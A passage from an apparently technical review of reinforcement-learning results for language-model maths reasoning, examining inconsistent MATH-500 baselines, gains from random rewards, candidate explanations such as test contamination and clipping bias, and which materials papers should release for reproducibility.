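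One of the seven papers reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on MATH-500, while *A Sober Look* reported 64.3%. The SimpleRL-Zoo and Absolute Zero papers reported 63.6% and 64.8%, so the higher figure doesn't depend on one group's software.

Readers objected at the time that the comparison sets a trained model's score from one evaluation against a starting model's score from another. A better prompt or answer parser might add 15 points to both models' scores, leaving the gain from RL unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that testing every model under one setup would be better, but they knew of no released checkpoints from the papers. They defended the narrower point that if better sampling settings and answer parsing can raise the score as much as RL did, the RL result is no evidence of better reasoning. That seems right, though it shows only that the original claims lack support,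 not that they are false.

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) includes a control that trained Qwen3-4B-Base on computer-generated counting problems and rewarded any finished response that stated a final answer, right or wrong. Accuracy on sampled answers rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, while greedy accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.7%. A paper that reported only sampled accuracy could have presented this as a gain of about 18 points, even though the reward ignored correctness. The control used only one seed.

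### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), the paper with the 49% baseline, made the most surprising claim of the seven. According to its abstract, as quoted by Chandak and colleagues, RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 28.8 points with correct rewards, 24.6 points with rewards for wrong answers, and 21.4 points with random rewards. The same false rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

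A low baseline explains part of the 21.4-point gain. The gain takes the model to about 70%, only 6 points above the baseline in *A Sober Look*. But the model did change during training, even though a random reward contains no information about which answers are right. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this change.

*Contamination* means that the model saw the test problems before RL. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested for contamination by giving models the first part of each MATH-500 problem and asking for the rest. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that false rewards push a contaminated model away from reasoning and towards retrieving stored answers. This would explain why the gains appeared in Qwen and often not in other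 models.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that other researchers had found contamination in test sets such as MATH-500. It objects that its own training data do not appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but this does not address the concern that the model memorised test problems.

Clipping could explain why random rewards improve results even if the model has not memorised the answers. If rewards are random, a token is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates should cancel out. Clipping can break that balance when the trainer makes several updates per batch. With a clip range of 0.2, a token with probability 0.9 has no effective upper limit, but clipping removes the gradient that lowers its probability once it falls to 0.72. A token with probability 0.1 has limits on both sides, at 0.08 and 0.12. Random rewards therefore tend to raise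 the probability of tokens that are already likely, which helps if the model's most probable answer is usually right.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a bias of this kind in a problem with two equally good choices. A plain policy gradient behaved as expected, while GRPO drifted towards whichever choice the starting policy preferred. This shows that the algorithm alone can produce a bias, but not how much the bias changes scores on MATH-500.

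The third explanation concerns what the starting model can already do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo-2 with random rewards. Two checkpoints trained on the same responses and rewards changed by different amounts. When random tokens replaced the questions, the result depended on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before them. The paper argues that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour the model already has, which some random updates then happen to reinforce.

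### When the surprising results hold

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three surprising claims across several models and kinds of task: that one training example can match a whole dataset, that rewards don't need to be accurate, and that training only on wrong answers can be enough. They measured how well each model already fit each task using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. The claims held only where this fit was strong. Where it was weak, the models learned little from these shortcuts, though ordinary RL with correct rewards still worked.

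This finding is more useful for predicting when to distrust a result than for explaining the cause. A model can have a high pass@k because it is good at mathematics or because it has memorised the test, so the finding is consistent with both contamination and the other explanations.

Random rewards can also fail when the starting model can already solve most of the problems. In Chaudhry's experiment, the starting model solved 98% of a sample of test problems at least once in 64 attempts. Training with random rewards lowered greedy accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7%, while correct rewards raised it to 78.7%. Contamination was unlikely because a program had generated the problems, and clipping should have had little effect because the trainer made one update per batch. The failure is therefore consistent with both the contamination and clipping explanations and can't distinguish between them. The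 experiment also, again, used only one seed. A more informative experiment would train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, with and without clipping, and test it on both MATH-500 and equally hard problems written after the model's release.

Ordinary RL did well in the main part of the same study. Chaudhry compared GRPO with a simpler method, which samples answers once from the starting model and fine-tunes on the correct ones. Chaudhry used 27 runs to tune the simpler method and did not tune GRPO, but GRPO still scored 77.8% against 66.9%, with three seeds each. Chaudhry had registered this comparison and the criterion for success before training.

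Bauer and colleagues (2026) reported that GRPO learns from up to five times fewer examples when the training problems vary in difficulty. In Chaudhry's runs, training on mixed problems beat training on easy ones by 4.4 points on the main test, less than the 5.6 the criterion required, and scored 3 points lower on harder problems. Chaudhry also defined difficulty differently and used a base model, so the results don't settle the claim.

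### What a paper needs to release

Each kind of check needs different material. When a paper releases only its training code, other researchers can rerun the training, which takes the most compute, but the checks that need less compute are hard to do.

| Material | What others can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every scored response, with prompts and sampling settings, for the starting and trained models | Whether answer formats, truncation or marking errors explain the gain |
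| The trained checkpoint and the exact starting checkpoint | Whether the gain survives a common evaluation |
| Code at a fixed version, software container, launch script, training data and checker | Whether the training gives the same result again |
| Full configuration, the loss as the code computes it, and which listed techniques the best run used | Whether someone can rebuild the method without the code |
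| Curves and final scores for every seed, including failed runs | Whether the headline run was lucky |
| Results on a second model family and on problems newer than the models | Whether the claim depends on one model or on memorised problems |

The DAPO release provides nearly everything needed to rerun its experiments. For each rerun, nano-verl lists the code version, container image, hardware, launch script and training record, and a separate branch of the code stays frozen for people who want to repeat the original. The developers warn that the results may not hold if the setup is modified, and they recommend changing one thing at a time. One known problem is that a setting for faster sampling may make the trained model worse, and the developers had not found the cause.

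Reproducibility checklists help less than they could. *DyJR* (2026), a paper on another RL method, includes a checklist that asks whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results. *DyJR* answers no, because repeating some secondary analyses would require parameters and archived records that are missing. This answer is more useful to a reader than a yes without an explanation, but the checklist allows both.

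Chandak and colleagues ask for at least open checkpoints and the model's response to every test problem. The responses are easier to share. Eight answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 from the model before training, and eight more from the model after training, come to 8,000 texts, which anyone could grade again on a laptop.
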